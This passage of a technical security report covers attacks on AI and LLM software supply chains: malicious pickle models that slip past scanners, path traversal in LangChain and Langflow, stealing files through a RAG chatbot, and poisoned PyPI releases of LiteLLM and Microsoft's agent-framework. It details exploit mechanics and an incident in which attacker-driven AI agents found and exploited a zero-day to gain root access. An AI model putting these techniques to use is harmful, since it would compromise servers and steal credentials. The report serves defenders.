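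Anyone can publish a model on Hugging Face, just as anyone can publish a package on PyPI. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) reports that researchers have found many malicious repositories on Hugging Face that use pickle files, some of them for phishing.

PyTorch 2.6, released in January 2025, reduced the risk by making a restricted loader the default. The loader accepts the functions that rebuild arrays of numbers and rejects most others. Application developers can turn the restriction off, and may be tempted to when an older file won't load.

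### What scanners look for

Hugging Face scans uploaded pickle files. Loading a file to check it would be unsafe, so the scanner reads the file's instructions without running them and lists the functions it would import. According to *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024), Hugging Face gives a red flag to files that import functions such as exec or eval, and a milder flag to less suspicious imports, such as the PyTorch function that rebuilds an array.

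The same study counted 13,466 model files saved in unsafe formats, meaning formats that can carry code. Most of these files are presumably ordinary models. Hugging Face's scanner flagged 5,137 of them (38%). It missed the rest mainly because it checked only pickle and formats based on it, although other formats can also run code. The count is from 2024, so the scanner's coverage may have changed since.

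Scanners also miss malicious pickle files partly because their lists of forbidden functions are incomplete. As with PALChain's filter, this is because Python offers many ways to reach the same result. A list of permitted functions is stricter but raises false alarms about legitimate models that use unusual ones. *The Art of Hide and Seek* describes Hugging Face's scanner as a combination of both kinds of list and notes that the company continues to ask security researchers to help improve it.

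A scanner may also fail to examine the right data. A model file is often an archive of other files, and the library that loads it decides which of them to treat as pickle. If the scanner's rules for finding pickle data differ from the library's, the scanner can pass a file without reading the dangerous part. *DITTO* lists 13 file extensions that may contain pickle data. It also describes seven malicious files, built following an earlier study, that got past existing scanners because of complicated loading paths. All seven ran their harmless test code when loaded. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a file is safe, although a scanner warning is a good reason not to load it.

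### How far safetensors has replaced pickle

Safetensors removes the risk of code execution from model weight files instead of trying to detect malicious code in them, and by 2026 it has become the normal format for publishing large language models. Hugging Face's Transformers library saves new models in it by default. *PickleBall* (2025), a paper on loading pickle-based models more safely, cites a 2023 external security review of the safetensors library by the company Trail of Bits.

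Pickle hasn't disappeared, however. Researchers were still building defences for it in August 2025 (*PickleBall*) and October 2026 (*DITTO*), which suggests that people still load such files. Many older models exist only as pickle files, and some libraries save a whole model object, with its classes, which Safetensors can't store. A single percentage for pickle's use would be hard to interpret, because a repository may hold the same weights in both formats and the user's software decides which one to load.

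Converting an old pickle file to another format doesn't avoid the risk, because the converter normally has to load the pickle first. *Hijacking SafeTensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, which *PickleBall* cites, is about an attack on a conversion service. Conversion should run in a sandbox with no credentials, as should any other untrusted code.

A safetensors file also contains only a model's weights. Some models on Hugging Face come with the publisher's own Python files, which Transformers runs if the user turns on the trust_remote_code option, however safe the weights' format is. Safetensors doesn't show who made the weights or whether somebody has altered them. Signing model files is meant to show both, and is covered in the section on signed provenance.

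## Path traversal: reading and writing files outside the intended directory

Several attacks in the previous section needed write access to a store that the program later loaded. One way to get that access is path traversal, in which a file name supplied by an outsider makes a program read or write files outside its intended directory.

### From a name to a location

Suppose an application keeps uploaded documents in the directory /srv/app/uploads. When a user requests a document by name, the program joins this base directory to the name. A request for report.pdf opens /srv/app/uploads/report.pdf, as the developer intended. But two dots in a path mean "go up one directory", so the name ../settings.json produces /srv/app/uploads/../settings.json, and the operating system opens /srv/app/settings.json. With enough of these steps, the path reaches the top of the file system, and from there it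 can lead into any other directory.

Some names escape the base without any dots. Python's `os.path.join` discards the base if the second part starts with a slash, so joining /srv/app/uploads to /etc/hosts gives /etc/hosts. Docker attributes CVE-2026-24486, a flaw in a library that handles uploads, to this behavior. The flaw affects only applications set to keep the uploader's file name. A symbolic link, a file-system entry that points to another location, can also escape the base without dots. If the uploads directory contains a link named notes.pdf that points to the settings file, a request for notes.pdf opens the settings file.

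One check catches all of these. The program joins the base and the name, then resolves the result by applying every parent-directory step and following every link to find the actual location. It also resolves the base, in case that path contains a link, and compares the two paths part by part to test whether the location lies inside the base. For example, ../settings.json resolves to /srv/app/settings.json, which is outside /srv/app/uploads, so the program refuses the request. In Python, resolve() finds the location and is_relative_to() tests whether it is inside the base. If attackers can create links on the server, the program also has to make sure that nobody adds a link to the path between the check and the opening of the file.

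Developers often delete "../" from the name instead. This fails on ....//settings.json, because deleting the "../" in the middle leaves ../settings.json. Repeating the deletion until no "../" remains fixes this, but it doesn't block absolute paths or links.

Another common shortcut is to test whether the path begins with the same characters as the base. This test is useless before the path is resolved, since /srv/app/uploads/../settings.json begins with /srv/app/uploads. It can still fail after resolution. The name ../uploads-old/users.csv resolves to /srv/app/uploads-old/users.csv, which begins with the same characters but is in a different directory, so the program has to compare whole directory names.

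A program can also avoid path traversal by ignoring the supplied file name. *Breaking AI Orchestration, Part 1* (Lahav, 2026) describes an attempt by Rubrik Zero Labs, a security company's research group, to exploit an old Langflow upload route that required no login. The attempt failed because Langflow named each file after a hash of its contents and accepted only a fixed-format identifier as the folder. People could still fill the server's disk with uploads without logging in (CVE-2026-7528, scored 7.1), so the developers added a login requirement.

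### Reading: LangChain's prompt loader

LangChain can load a prompt from a configuration, which can name other files that hold parts of the prompt, such as its template or examples. According to Safety, `load_prompt()` and `load_prompt_from_config()` accepted absolute paths and `../` sequences when locating these files. Anyone who could influence a configuration could therefore make the server read a file of their choice (CVE-2026-34070).

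The only limit was the file's extension, which had to be .txt for templates and .json or .yaml for examples (GCVE, 2026, reproducing the project's advisory). This happens to protect some secrets, such as private SSH keys, which usually have no extension. Many others remain exposed, including API keys that cloud platforms supply as text files, Docker's config.json, which can hold passwords for container registries, and configuration files for Kubernetes (a system for running containers) and for build pipelines (CraftedSignal, 2026).

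The file's text ends up in a prompt, so the attacker also needs a way to see it, perhaps by getting the model to repeat it. Only applications that pass outsiders' configurations to these functions are at risk, such as a website where users import each other's prompts. CraftedSignal has no figures for victims.

The fix came out in March 2026 in langchain-core 1.2.22. Corgea's *LangChain Core has Path Traversal vulnerabilites in legacy `load_prompt` functions* describes a check that refuses absolute paths and paths with parent-directory steps, unless the programmer sets an argument named `allow_dangerous_paths`. Refusing a suspicious path is much safer than deleting the dots, because the program never uses an edited version. NVD tags the advisory as containing an exploit, so operators had reason to update quickly.

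The developers also deprecated the two functions and now recommend load() and loads(). The replacements had the LangGrinch flaw, but version 1.2.22 includes the December 2025 patch for it.

### Writing: Langflow's upload endpoint

When a browser uploads a file, it sends the file's name along with the contents, and an attacker can put any text in the name field. In CVE-2026-5027, Langflow's upload endpoint, `/api/v2/files`, joined this name to the path of the user's storage folder without checking it. An attacker could therefore include `../` in the name to write a file anywhere the server process had permission to write.

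GCVE's *Langflow has an Arbitrary File Write (RCE) via v2 API* (2026) covers CVE-2026-33309, which appears to be the same fault under a second number, and explains how it survived an earlier fix. The developers had added a check for file names in URLs, but an uploaded file's name arrives in the request body, which that check didn't cover, and the storage code had no check. The advisory recommends keeping only the last part of the supplied name and adding a containment check to the storage code, so that every upload route is protected.

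Tenable, the security company that found CVE-2026-5027, tried to reach Langflow's maintainers three times in January and February 2026 and published the flaw on 27 March, according to The Hacker News (2026). Langflow 1.9.0 fixed it on 15 April, about three months after Tenable's first attempt, although The Stack puts the maintainers' delay at six months.

Whether the attacker needed a login depends on the server's settings. The 8.8 score in MITRE's *Langflow* (2026) assumes an account with low privileges. However, SecurityWeek's *Hackers Exploit Langflow Vulnerability for Remote Code Execution* cites VulnCheck's warning that the default auto-login setting described earlier let attackers reach the endpoint without credentials. If no account is needed, the score rises to 9.8.

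VulnCheck added the flaw to its own list of exploited vulnerabilities on 8 June 2026, and its first public description mentioned only attackers writing what looked like test files. Its later analysis showed that a more serious attack had begun earlier. In *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity describe a decoy that VulnCheck set up on 12 May with Langflow 1.6.9 and auto-login on. By 20 May an attacker was typing commands on it. Over the following weeks the attacker installed remote-access software, an hourly scheduled job to keep access, and a Python program that ran for about 20 seconds, collecting credentials and sending them out.

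The first of these intrusions came 35 days after the fix, so operators who updated within a month would have avoided it. Attackers may have hit other servers earlier, since this is only the earliest intrusion VulnCheck has described, and VulnCheck's decoy was just eight days old at the time. CISA's KEV was a poor guide here, because CVE-2026-5027 has no KEV date in VulnCheck's table of exploited Langflow flaws, which runs to August.

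The widely quoted figure of about 7,000 exposed Langflow instances, most of them in North America, comes from Censys, a company that scans the internet. It counts publicly reachable servers, whatever their version or settings. Reiter and colleagues put the number of hosts still vulnerable in the hundreds. The two figures come from different companies at different times, so the difference between them doesn't measure how many operators installed the fix.

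Other parts of Langflow had similar flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-8859* (2026) describes a component that fetches data from a web address and can save the reply to a file. The component took the file's name from the server's reply without cleaning it, so an attacker who controlled that server could write files on the Langflow machine without sending Langflow a request. The flaw affects versions up to 1.10.0 and has a score of 9.9. IBM describes another, CVE-2026-9138, in the component that saves a flow's output. A containment check in the upload storage code probably wouldn't have stopped either one, because these components appear to build their own paths. Developers have to put the check in a function that every component uses to open files, or repeat it wherever a component opens a file.

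### How a written file becomes running code

To run code by writing a file, an attacker needs a program that will later load the file from a known location and treat it as code or instructions. Servers have many files that programs load this way. GCVE's advisory mentions Langflow's own Python components, which the server executes, and the file listing the keys allowed to log in over SSH, a standard for remote access. An attacker who adds a key to that file can log in and run commands without a password.

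If a program loads pickle files, an attacker can replace one with a malicious version and wait for the program to load it. A new file can also change who the program trusts. IBM warns of further compromise if an attacker destroys Langflow's cryptographic keys and controls their replacements. An attacker who knew the replacement key could plausibly forge login tokens.

Python has startup files, which the interpreter loads before it runs any program. One of them is called sitecustomize.py. A web server that is already running won't notice a new copy, but the next Python process on the machine will load it if it is in one of the directories that Python searches. (Attackers also put startup files in malicious packages, which the next section covers.)

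The operating system's file permissions are the main limit on path traversal. If a server process runs under a restricted account that can write only to its data directory, an attacker has far fewer places to put a file. Many containers, however, run their main process as root, the account with full control of the system, because that is simplest.

### AI agents and the medical imaging server

A break-in at an East Asian university in September 2026 followed all of these steps. The target was MONAI Label, an open-source server that helps researchers annotate medical images with AI. MONAI Label is not an LLM framework, but its upload function used a file's name without checking it, and its training function started new Python processes.

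Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* reports, citing Amazon's threat researchers, that the attackers used Cairn, an open-source security testing tool that runs AI agents. The operator gave the agents a list of university network addresses and the goal "obtain shell access". When the agents reached MONAI Label, they took about 11 minutes to map its functions, find that the upload's file name could contain parent-directory steps, and write a file outside the intended directory. In a later session they wrote a sitecustomize.py file that opened a connection back to the attackers, then asked the server to start a training job. The job started a new Python process, which loaded the file and gave the agents a command line as root.

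The title of IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes* is misleading, because the 11 minutes end with the first file write and the agents gained root access in a later session. The agents were also less efficient overall than that figure suggests. They spent about 16 hours and 148 actions failing to take over a database server at another university, and elsewhere they tried more than 30,000 username and password combinations without success. The operator also stepped in for one session to give them a route into a second university's network.

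Amazon reconstructed the attack from the attackers' own records, which it found on a Cairn server they had left open to the internet. The sequence of steps is therefore fairly well documented, although the public account depends on Amazon's reading of those records. Amazon linked the campaign to China with only moderate confidence, but it was highly confident that the flaw was a zero-day because it found no earlier advisory, fix or mention of it.

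Intruder's *CVE-2026-133968* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 9.8 and says it can be exploited without logging in, in every version up to 0.8.5. The project published its advisory on 18 November, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026), and Amazon's report followed two days later. For a few days, operators knew about the flaw but had no patched release to install, as The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reported at the time. Version 0.8.6 was released on 22 November. CISA added the flaw to KEV the next day and gave federal agencies until 26 November, according to Networks Asia's *Weekly Security Brief* (2026). By that deadline, Suriq's *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (2026) was recommending version 0.8.8.

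Mynavi News reports that the maintainers also advise keeping the server off untrusted networks, turning on authentication and running it under an unprivileged account. Such an account would have denied the agents root access, and might have stopped the attack altogether if it couldn't write to any directory that Python searches at startup. Operators of an exposed older version should check for unexpected file changes before putting the server back into service, because an update may not remove files that an attacker planted.

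### Stealing files through document retrieval

Rubrik Zero Labs also found a way to read files from a Langflow server by asking a chatbot about them. Lahav calls the attack RAGPull, after retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the document search described in the first section.

When a user uploads an archive, Langflow's file parser unpacks it into a temporary directory and extracts the text of each document. A tar archive can contain symbolic links as well as files, so an attacker could upload one containing a "document.docx" that was really a link to a file on the server. The parser followed the link, and Langflow stored the text of the server's file in the vector store with the other documents. The attacker could then retrieve the text by asking the chatbot for it.

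The name "document.docx" contains no "..", so a check on names alone would have passed it. Resolving the path would have shown that it led outside the temporary directory. Refusing links during unpacking also works, and recent versions of Python can reject those that point outside the destination.

To run code, the attacker had to steal a password this way. Operators can set Langflow's superuser name and password through environment variables. In a container, the first process normally has these variables, and Linux exposes each process's environment variables as a file. An attacker who linked to that file could ask the chatbot for the password, log in as the superuser and run Python through Langflow's normal features.

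This flaw, CVE-2026-7524, has a score of 9.8, but the full attack works only under certain conditions. The application must let the attacker upload archives to its document collection and ask questions about their contents. The operator must have supplied the password through environment variables, Langflow must have permission to read the first process's variables, and the attacker must be able to reach the login page. Lahav considers a container deployment likely but gives no figures for how many servers meet these conditions. Uploading archives and asking questions about them is enough to steal files, which could be serious on its own.

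The developers fixed the parser on 1 May 2026. As with Ruflo's altered memory, the fix doesn't remove what an earlier attack stored, so the operator also has to delete the entry from the vector store and change the password.

### Files passed straight to the model

Langflow's endpoint for public flows, where strangers could once submit their own Python, also had a less severe flaw, CVE-2026-48520 (score 6.1). A request could list files for the model to read, and Langflow didn't limit the list to files the visitor had uploaded. The paths could point to the server's disk or to Amazon's S3 storage service.

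The score is modest partly because reading a file this way is uncertain. OSV's *Langflow* (2026) rates the attack complexity as high and describes a potential file-read vulnerability that depends on how the owner configured the flow. In Lahav's report, which Kodem reproduces, Langflow passes the file to the model as an image, and getting the contents back "depends on the specific LLM configuration". A model given a password file instead of a picture may return nothing useful. Lahav writes that the team "did not exploit this fully" but believes code execution might be possible. No public evidence confirms that, so operators should treat the flaw as a possible leak of files.

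Lahav dates the fix to 15 April 2026, the day Langflow 1.9.0 came out, but OSV lists 1.10.0 as the first safe version. Version 1.9.0 probably does not include the fix.

A similar flaw remained in the endpoint for logged-in users. *Langflow is vulnerable to arbitrary local file read due to path traversal* (Lutra Security, September 2026) reports it in versions 1.0.0 to 1.11.2 (CVE-2026-19306). Here Langflow put the file's contents into the prompt as text, so the attacker didn't need a model that could interpret a false image. The attacker could read files including Langflow's database, other users' uploads and the keys used to sign login tokens.

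Langflow also sent the contents to whichever model service the flow used. If that service belongs to another company, a copy of the secret may stay in its records, so the operator has to replace the secret even if the attacker never saw the reply.

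## Poisoned releases of AI packages

In March 2026 attackers planted malware in releases of the model gateway LiteLLM, and in November someone did the same to Microsoft's agent-framework, a Python library for building AI agents. In both cases the malware appeared on the public registry PyPI as a new version under the project's real name.

### How a genuine package comes to carry malware

Many projects use an API token, a long password that a program sends with each upload, to prove to a registry that the upload comes from their maintainers. PyPI has required publishers to have two-factor authentication since the start of 2024, but tokens work without a second factor because an automated build can't type in a code from a phone. Anyone who copies the token can therefore publish a new version. PyPI's *Incident Report* on the LiteLLM attack notes that these tokens are long-lived, so a thief can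 use one much later if the maintainers never notice the theft.

Attackers can also take over a maintainer's account and do whatever the maintainer can do on that service, which on GitHub may include changing the source code. The security company StepSecurity describes a repository to which an attacker had added a malicious program and a task that ran it when a developer opened the folder in the editor VS Code. The attacker used the account of a contributor whose credentials attackers had already used in an attack on PyPI on 19 May 2026. Attackers can therefore use one person's stolen credentials in several attacks if nobody revokes their access.

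Other attackers compromise the build pipeline, the automated workflow that tests, builds and publishes a release. PyPI warns about workflows that outsiders can trigger with text they control, such as the title of a proposed code change. If the workflow pastes that title into a shell command, the outsider can run commands inside the build. The project's own system may then publish the malware with all the usual signs of a genuine release. Attackers published malware through the build systems of Ultralytics, an image-recognition package, and TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. A later section covers both cases.

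### Look-alike names

Most malware on PyPI is in packages that were malicious from the start. Attackers commonly create a "typosquat", a new package whose name resembles a well-known one, and wait for people to install it by mistake. PyPI reports 700 to 800 new projects every day, so checking them all is difficult.

OSV's *MAL-2026-2725* (2026) records malicious code in an npm package called agent-framework-web. The record doesn't connect the package to Microsoft's library, and the similar names may be a coincidence, since "agent framework" is a generic phrase. But a developer looking for a web version of Microsoft's library could easily have picked it.

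Checking a package's name, publisher and history often helps users avoid a look-alike, but it doesn't help against a poisoned release, because all three are genuine. *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten*, an article in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator, reports that both malicious versions of agent-framework came from the real PyPI publisher associated with Microsoft.

### How one release reaches other projects

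Developers often accept a range of package versions instead of naming one. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* gives the example of a project that accepts agent-framework 1.26 or later. The installer normally picks the newest version that fits, so a build that ran while a malicious release was available on 17 November got the malware.

A project can also receive a poisoned package through its other dependencies. If a company's chatbot uses an agent library that calls models through LiteLLM, a fresh installation installs the newest version of LiteLLM that the agent library accepts. The company's developers may not know that they use LiteLLM, so they might overlook a warning about it.

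Automated builds increase the exposure because they often install every package from scratch, many times a day. A lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every package, keeps a build on the versions it already had. It would have failed to protect agent-framework's users only if somebody created or updated it while a malicious version was available, so IT-Administrator's article is too broad in claiming that lock files would not have protected them. *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update* (Taylor, 2026), Microsoft's statement on the attack, lists installing without a lock file and merging an automated update among the ways users could have received the malware.

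The attacker poisoned only agent-framework, the top package in Microsoft's set. It is a "meta-package", whose main job is to install other packages, and according to Taylor the others were unaffected. The malicious versions still required the genuine agent-framework-core 1.26.0, so the framework worked normally and developers had no reason to look for a problem.

### Code that runs when Python starts

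Python packages usually come as "wheels", archives that the installer unpacks into a directory named site-packages without running the package's code. Malware in an ordinary module therefore does nothing until a program imports that module, which never happens on some of the machines where the package is installed.

A .pth file removes that delay, because Python reads every .pth file in site-packages each time it starts. These files mainly let packages add directories to the list Python searches for code, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with "import". In agent-framework 1.26.2, the .pth file was 23 bytes long and held a single line, which imported the attacker's module. The module then started a program that stole credentials.

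Any Python program in the same environment could therefore start the malware, even a short script with no connection to AI. The package installer pip is itself a Python program, so using it to remove the bad version could have started the malware again. StepSecurity advised users to isolate affected machines before running Python or pip, according to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework*.

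The attackers at the East Asian university needed a path traversal flaw to plant their startup file, but here the victim's installer wrote the file.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

The LiteLLM attack began with Trivy, an open-source vulnerability scanner from Aqua Security that many projects run in their build pipelines. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) attributes the campaign to a group called TeamPCP and traces it back to 19 March 2026, when the attackers used stolen credentials to create a malicious Trivy version, 0.69.4. Trivy's normal release process then distributed it through Docker Hub, GitHub's and Amazon's container registries, and Linux packages.

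The attackers also tampered with the ready-made steps that projects use to run Trivy on GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service. Projects usually refer to such a step by a tag, such as a version number, that points to one copy of the code. Anyone with enough control of the repository can point the tag at a different copy. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags on Trivy's main step, and all seven on its setup step, to malicious code. A project that used one of those tags ran the malware in its next build, even though the project's own files had not changed.

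The malicious steps read the memory of the build process and searched the places where credentials are usually stored. They encrypted what they found and sent it to a domain whose name was a misspelling of Aqua Security. If sending it failed and the malware had a usable GitHub token from the victim, it created a public repository and uploaded the stolen data there.

The attackers quickly used the stolen credentials against more projects. Between 20 and 22 March they spread a worm through npm. For each npm token it stole, the worm looked up which packages the token could publish, raised their version numbers and republished them with the malware. It kept the original description pages, so the packages looked normal. Datadog Security Labs counted 28 infected packages from one publisher and 16 from another, plus a few more. On 22 March the same infrastructure was serving a script that wiped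 machines whose time zone and language settings pointed to Iran. The next day the attackers poisoned two build steps and two editor extensions connected with Checkmarx, another security company.

PyPI attributes the LiteLLM releases to an API token that leaked through the compromised Trivy scanner. A scanner can read the publishing token if it runs in the same job as the publishing step or in an environment that holds the same secrets. On 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's GitHub repository had no matching releases, so a user who reviewed the source code there would have found nothing wrong.

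### What the LiteLLM malware did

The two versions carried the same malware but started it differently. In 1.82.7, the attackers put it in the gateway's proxy server module, so it ran when a program imported that module. In 1.82.8, they added a .pth file, so it ran whenever Python started. PyPI's description of the malware as running "on install" is a simplification. A machine that installed only 1.82.7 and never imported the proxy module may not have run the malware, but Datadog Security Labs advises operators not to assume this without proof.

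The malware collected environment variables, including any model and cloud keys kept there. It also took SSH keys, cloud and database credentials, Docker and Kubernetes settings, shell history, cryptocurrency wallet files and secrets from build systems. It encrypted the data with a one-time key, encrypted that key with the attackers' public key, and sent the result to a domain that looked like LiteLLM's own. Only the attackers' private key can reverse this encryption, so victims who recorded the outgoing traffic can't read it to find out which secrets were stolen.

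The malware then installed a background service under the user's account, with a name that suggested system monitoring. The service repeatedly contacted an address the attackers controlled and ran whatever program they placed there. Uninstalling LiteLLM doesn't remove the service.

If the malware found a usable Kubernetes credential, it could also start highly privileged containers across the cluster of machines that Kubernetes manages, giving the attackers access to machines that had never installed LiteLLM. Datadog Security Labs therefore recommends rebuilding critical systems from clean images and replacing every credential the affected program could reach, starting with those that can publish code. The Trivy theft shows why those come first, since each stolen publishing token gave the attackers another package to poison.

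### How long the LiteLLM and telnyx releases were available

Published estimates of LiteLLM's exposure range from about 40 minutes to three hours. PyPI measured 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, which stops people from downloading a release. Its figure is the most reliable because PyPI stores the upload times and carried out the quarantine. The first user report arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined the package 1 hour 12 minutes later. Thirteen users reported the package.

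The malicious versions had more than 119,000 downloads in that window. This count can overstate the harm, because an automated build may download the same package dozens of times a day, company mirrors and security scanners download packages without using them, and some machines with 1.82.7 never ran the malware. It can also understate the harm, because a single download may end up in a container image that a company runs on hundreds of machines.

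PyPI used downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions to estimate how many installations take whatever version is newest. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installations a week, or roughly 1,700 a minute. The malicious versions averaged about 780 downloads a minute, some 45% of the usual rate, and PyPI gives the share as 40 to 50%. The estimate is rough because it assumes that 24 March was an ordinary day and that downloads correspond to installations, but it suggests that a large share of LiteLLM's users would have run an attacker's code within hours of its publication.

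On 27 March the attackers published malicious versions 4.87.1 and 4.87.2 of telnyx, a library for telephone services. Telnyx is not an LLM framework, but PyPI traces both its compromise and LiteLLM's to the Trivy breach. When a program imported the library, the malware downloaded a sound file with a second program hidden in the audio data, presumably because network monitoring is unlikely to flag a sound file. The second program stole credentials and encrypted them with the same public key as the LiteLLM malware, which is strong evidence that the same people were responsible.

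The telnyx versions were available for 3 hours 42 minutes, over an hour longer than LiteLLM's. PyPI had a system that could quarantine such packages without staff action, based on reports, with extra weight given to those from trusted researchers. The first report still took 1 hour 45 minutes to arrive, and the quarantine came 1 hour 57 minutes after that. The response may have been slower because fewer people use telnyx, so fewer were in a position to notice.

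Both projects have since adopted trusted publishing, which replaces the stored API token with a short-lived identity token issued to the build workflow.

### Two versions of agent-framework in 33 minutes

Microsoft published agent-framework 1.26.0, the last clean release, on 12 November 2026. An attacker uploaded 1.26.1 at 20:35 UTC on 17 November. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked to push login-stealing malware*, PyPI quarantined it after 31 minutes. The attacker uploaded 1.26.2 two minutes later, at 21:08, and PyPI removed it after about eight minutes.

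The other published times roughly agree. Aikido puts the end of the exposure at about 21:20, and *agent-framework compromised*, by the security company Endor Labs, reports that 1.26.2 had become the newest available release by 21:13. Endor Labs also says it detected both versions within three minutes of publication. If so, most of the 31 minutes went on reporting the malware, confirming it and acting on the report.

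The quarantine blocked one release, but the attacker could still publish another and used it to improve the malware. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), an analysis for the security company Wiz, reports new file names in 1.26.2, so an operator who searched only for the files from 1.26.1 would have missed it. The malware in 1.26.2 also searched more places for credentials and tried to get identity tokens from GitHub Actions.

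Both versions searched environment variables for names containing words such as TOKEN, SECRET and AZURE, and read the variables of up to 300 other running programs. They copied credential files for Azure's command-line tool, Git, Docker, npm, pip and Hugging Face. Unlike the LiteLLM malware, they installed no background service and downloaded no further programs, but they ran as long as their files stayed in site-packages.

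| | LiteLLM | telnyx | agent-framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date (2026) | 24 March | 27 March | 17 November |
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7, 1.82.8 | 4.87.1, 4.87.2 | 1.26.1, 1.26.2 |
| What started the malware | importing the proxy module (1.82.7), any start of Python (1.82.8) | importing the library | any start of Python |
| Time available | 2 h 32 min | 3 h 42 min | about 31 min and 8 min |
| Downloads | over 119,000, counted by PyPI | no total given | perhaps 150 to 190, estimated |

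The download estimate for agent-framework is much weaker than the count for LiteLLM. TechRadar estimated around 150 downloads from the package's average of about 6,900 a day, or 287 an hour. That fits the 31 minutes the first poisoned version was available, and including the second version's eight minutes gives about 190. Both figures assume that downloads ran at the average rate and that every download fetched the newest release, although many users would have requested an older version.

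Read gives a better indication of the number of thefts. The malware sent its data to webhook.site, a public service that displays any request sent to an address. The attacker used the free tier, which stops recording after 100 requests, and Read reported on the day of the attack that the address had recorded at most 50. There may have been well under 50 victims, because the malware ran each time Python started and one machine could have sent several requests. However, infected machines could have sent more data after Read published the figure. Even a few victims could mean serious damage, because each request could contain working credentials for a company's cloud account.

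Removing a package from PyPI doesn't delete copies that people have already downloaded. Taylor tells users to check lock files, build logs, container images, company mirrors and pip's own cache. The malware was on PyPI for 39 minutes, but a company with an infected container image could still be running it weeks later.

### Why replacing passwords isn't enough

After credentials are stolen, operators normally "rotate" them, replacing each password or key so that the stolen copy stops working. Rotation works well for secrets stored in files, but many cloud systems now avoid storing secrets. An Azure machine with a "managed identity" can instead request temporary access tokens from an internal service, such as the metadata service mentioned in the first section. A build workflow can also get temporary access tokens by presenting an OIDC token, a short-lived signed statement of its identity,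 if the company has set Azure to trust that workflow.

Malware on the machine can make the same requests as a legitimate program. According to Read, the agent-framework malware requested managed-identity tokens for 12 Azure resources, including storage, Key Vault (where companies keep secrets) and Microsoft Graph (which gives access to data such as user accounts and email).

These tokens have no underlying password for the operator to replace. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Help Net Security that a build system able to request new tokens "is itself a credential". If an operator had rotated every stored secret but left the malware in place, the malware would have sent the attacker new tokens the next time Python started. StepSecurity warned that rotation also doesn't cancel tokens that Azure has already issued.

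The tokens expire, usually within a day, and removing the malware stops it from requesting more. The longer-lasting risk is what the attacker did while a token worked, such as copying secrets out of Key Vault or creating an account that remains after the token expires. An operator therefore has to find out what the machine's identity was allowed to do and whether an attacker used that access. Taylor recommends reviewing cloud and build logs from 17 November onwards, and StepSecurity recommends reviewing the roles and trust settings attached to each identity.

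StepSecurity pointed out that the code only attempts the requests, and nobody has confirmed that Azure or GitHub issued a token to it. A machine with no managed identity has no managed-identity token to steal. Operators who installed either version still have good reason to assume their account was compromised and check the logs, because an undetected intruder would do much more harm than an unnecessary check.

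### The cause of the agent-framework attack

Wiz's first report described the cause as unconfirmed but included some evidence about the upload. Microsoft normally publishes agent-framework as both a wheel and a source archive, together with a matching version of agent-framework-core. Version 1.26.1 was published only as a wheel, without a new core package. The repository had no tag for 1.26.1, and its main branch did not contain the malicious code. Read concludes that somebody may have built the package outside the normal process and uploaded it directly.

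Attackers had used the same method against Microsoft six months earlier, in May 2026, when they uploaded three malicious versions of durabletask to PyPI within 35 minutes. Durabletask is Microsoft's library for a service that manages long-running tasks on Azure. StepSecurity found no matching tags, releases or build runs in Microsoft's repository. Read attributes that attack to a stolen PyPI token but has not linked the two incidents, and direct uploads are too common to link them on that basis alone.

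In a statement on 25 November, eight days after the attack, Taylor confirmed that the uploads were unauthorised but gave no cause. Taylor also confirmed that the malicious code was in the published packages, not in the repository, but Microsoft was still keeping the repository closed until it was confident that reopening it was safe.

*Китайски хакери удариха хранилище на Microsoft чрез AI агенти*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa that cites The Register, attributes the problem to unauthorised access to an administrator's account in Microsoft's GitHub organisation. Microsoft has not confirmed this. The article also quotes a Microsoft spokesperson as saying that the company had made some repositories private while it investigated possible malicious content. The closed repository would fit a breached GitHub account, but a company might also close a repository after losing only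 a PyPI token.

Taylor also doesn't mention whether the two releases carried attestations, signed statements that can link a package to the workflow that built it. PyPI notes that attestations can help users detect a release that skipped the project's usual workflow. If earlier releases had attestations but versions 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 did not, that would suggest someone stole a token and uploaded the packages directly. Valid attestations from Microsoft's own workflow would instead suggest a compromised build, and Microsoft would have to examine the pipeline as well as its passwords.

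## How signed provenance and transparency logs work

PyPI has accepted attestations since November 2024. These are signed statements that could help explain the attack on agent-framework. Provenance is an attestation that links a file to the repository, commit, workflow and builder that produced it.

PyPI once let maintainers upload PGP signatures, each made with a private key that the maintainer kept for years. *PEP 740* (Woodruff, Tuesca and Ingram, 2024), the standard that defines PyPI's attestations, reports that PyPI stopped accepting PGP signatures in May 2023. Few uploads had one, and nobody could match most of the signatures to a public key. Attestations replace the personal key with the identity of the build workflow.

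### From a commit to a signed file

*Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations*, on snarky.ca, reproduces PyPI's record for version 26.0 of `packaging`, a Python library that other tools use to compare version numbers. That version came from the GitHub repository `pypa/packaging` through a workflow file named `publish.yml`. A release like this goes through the following steps.

GitHub Actions runs the workflow on a temporary machine, which downloads the source code at one commit and builds the wheel. The workflow then computes the wheel's SHA-256 hash, which doesn't show where the file came from. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations* notes that the malicious LiteLLM releases also had valid hashes.

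To establish the file's origin, the workflow asks GitHub for an OIDC token, the signed identity token mentioned in the previous section. The token contains the repository, the workflow file, the branch or tag, and the commit. GitHub fills in these details, so the workflow's author can't falsify them.

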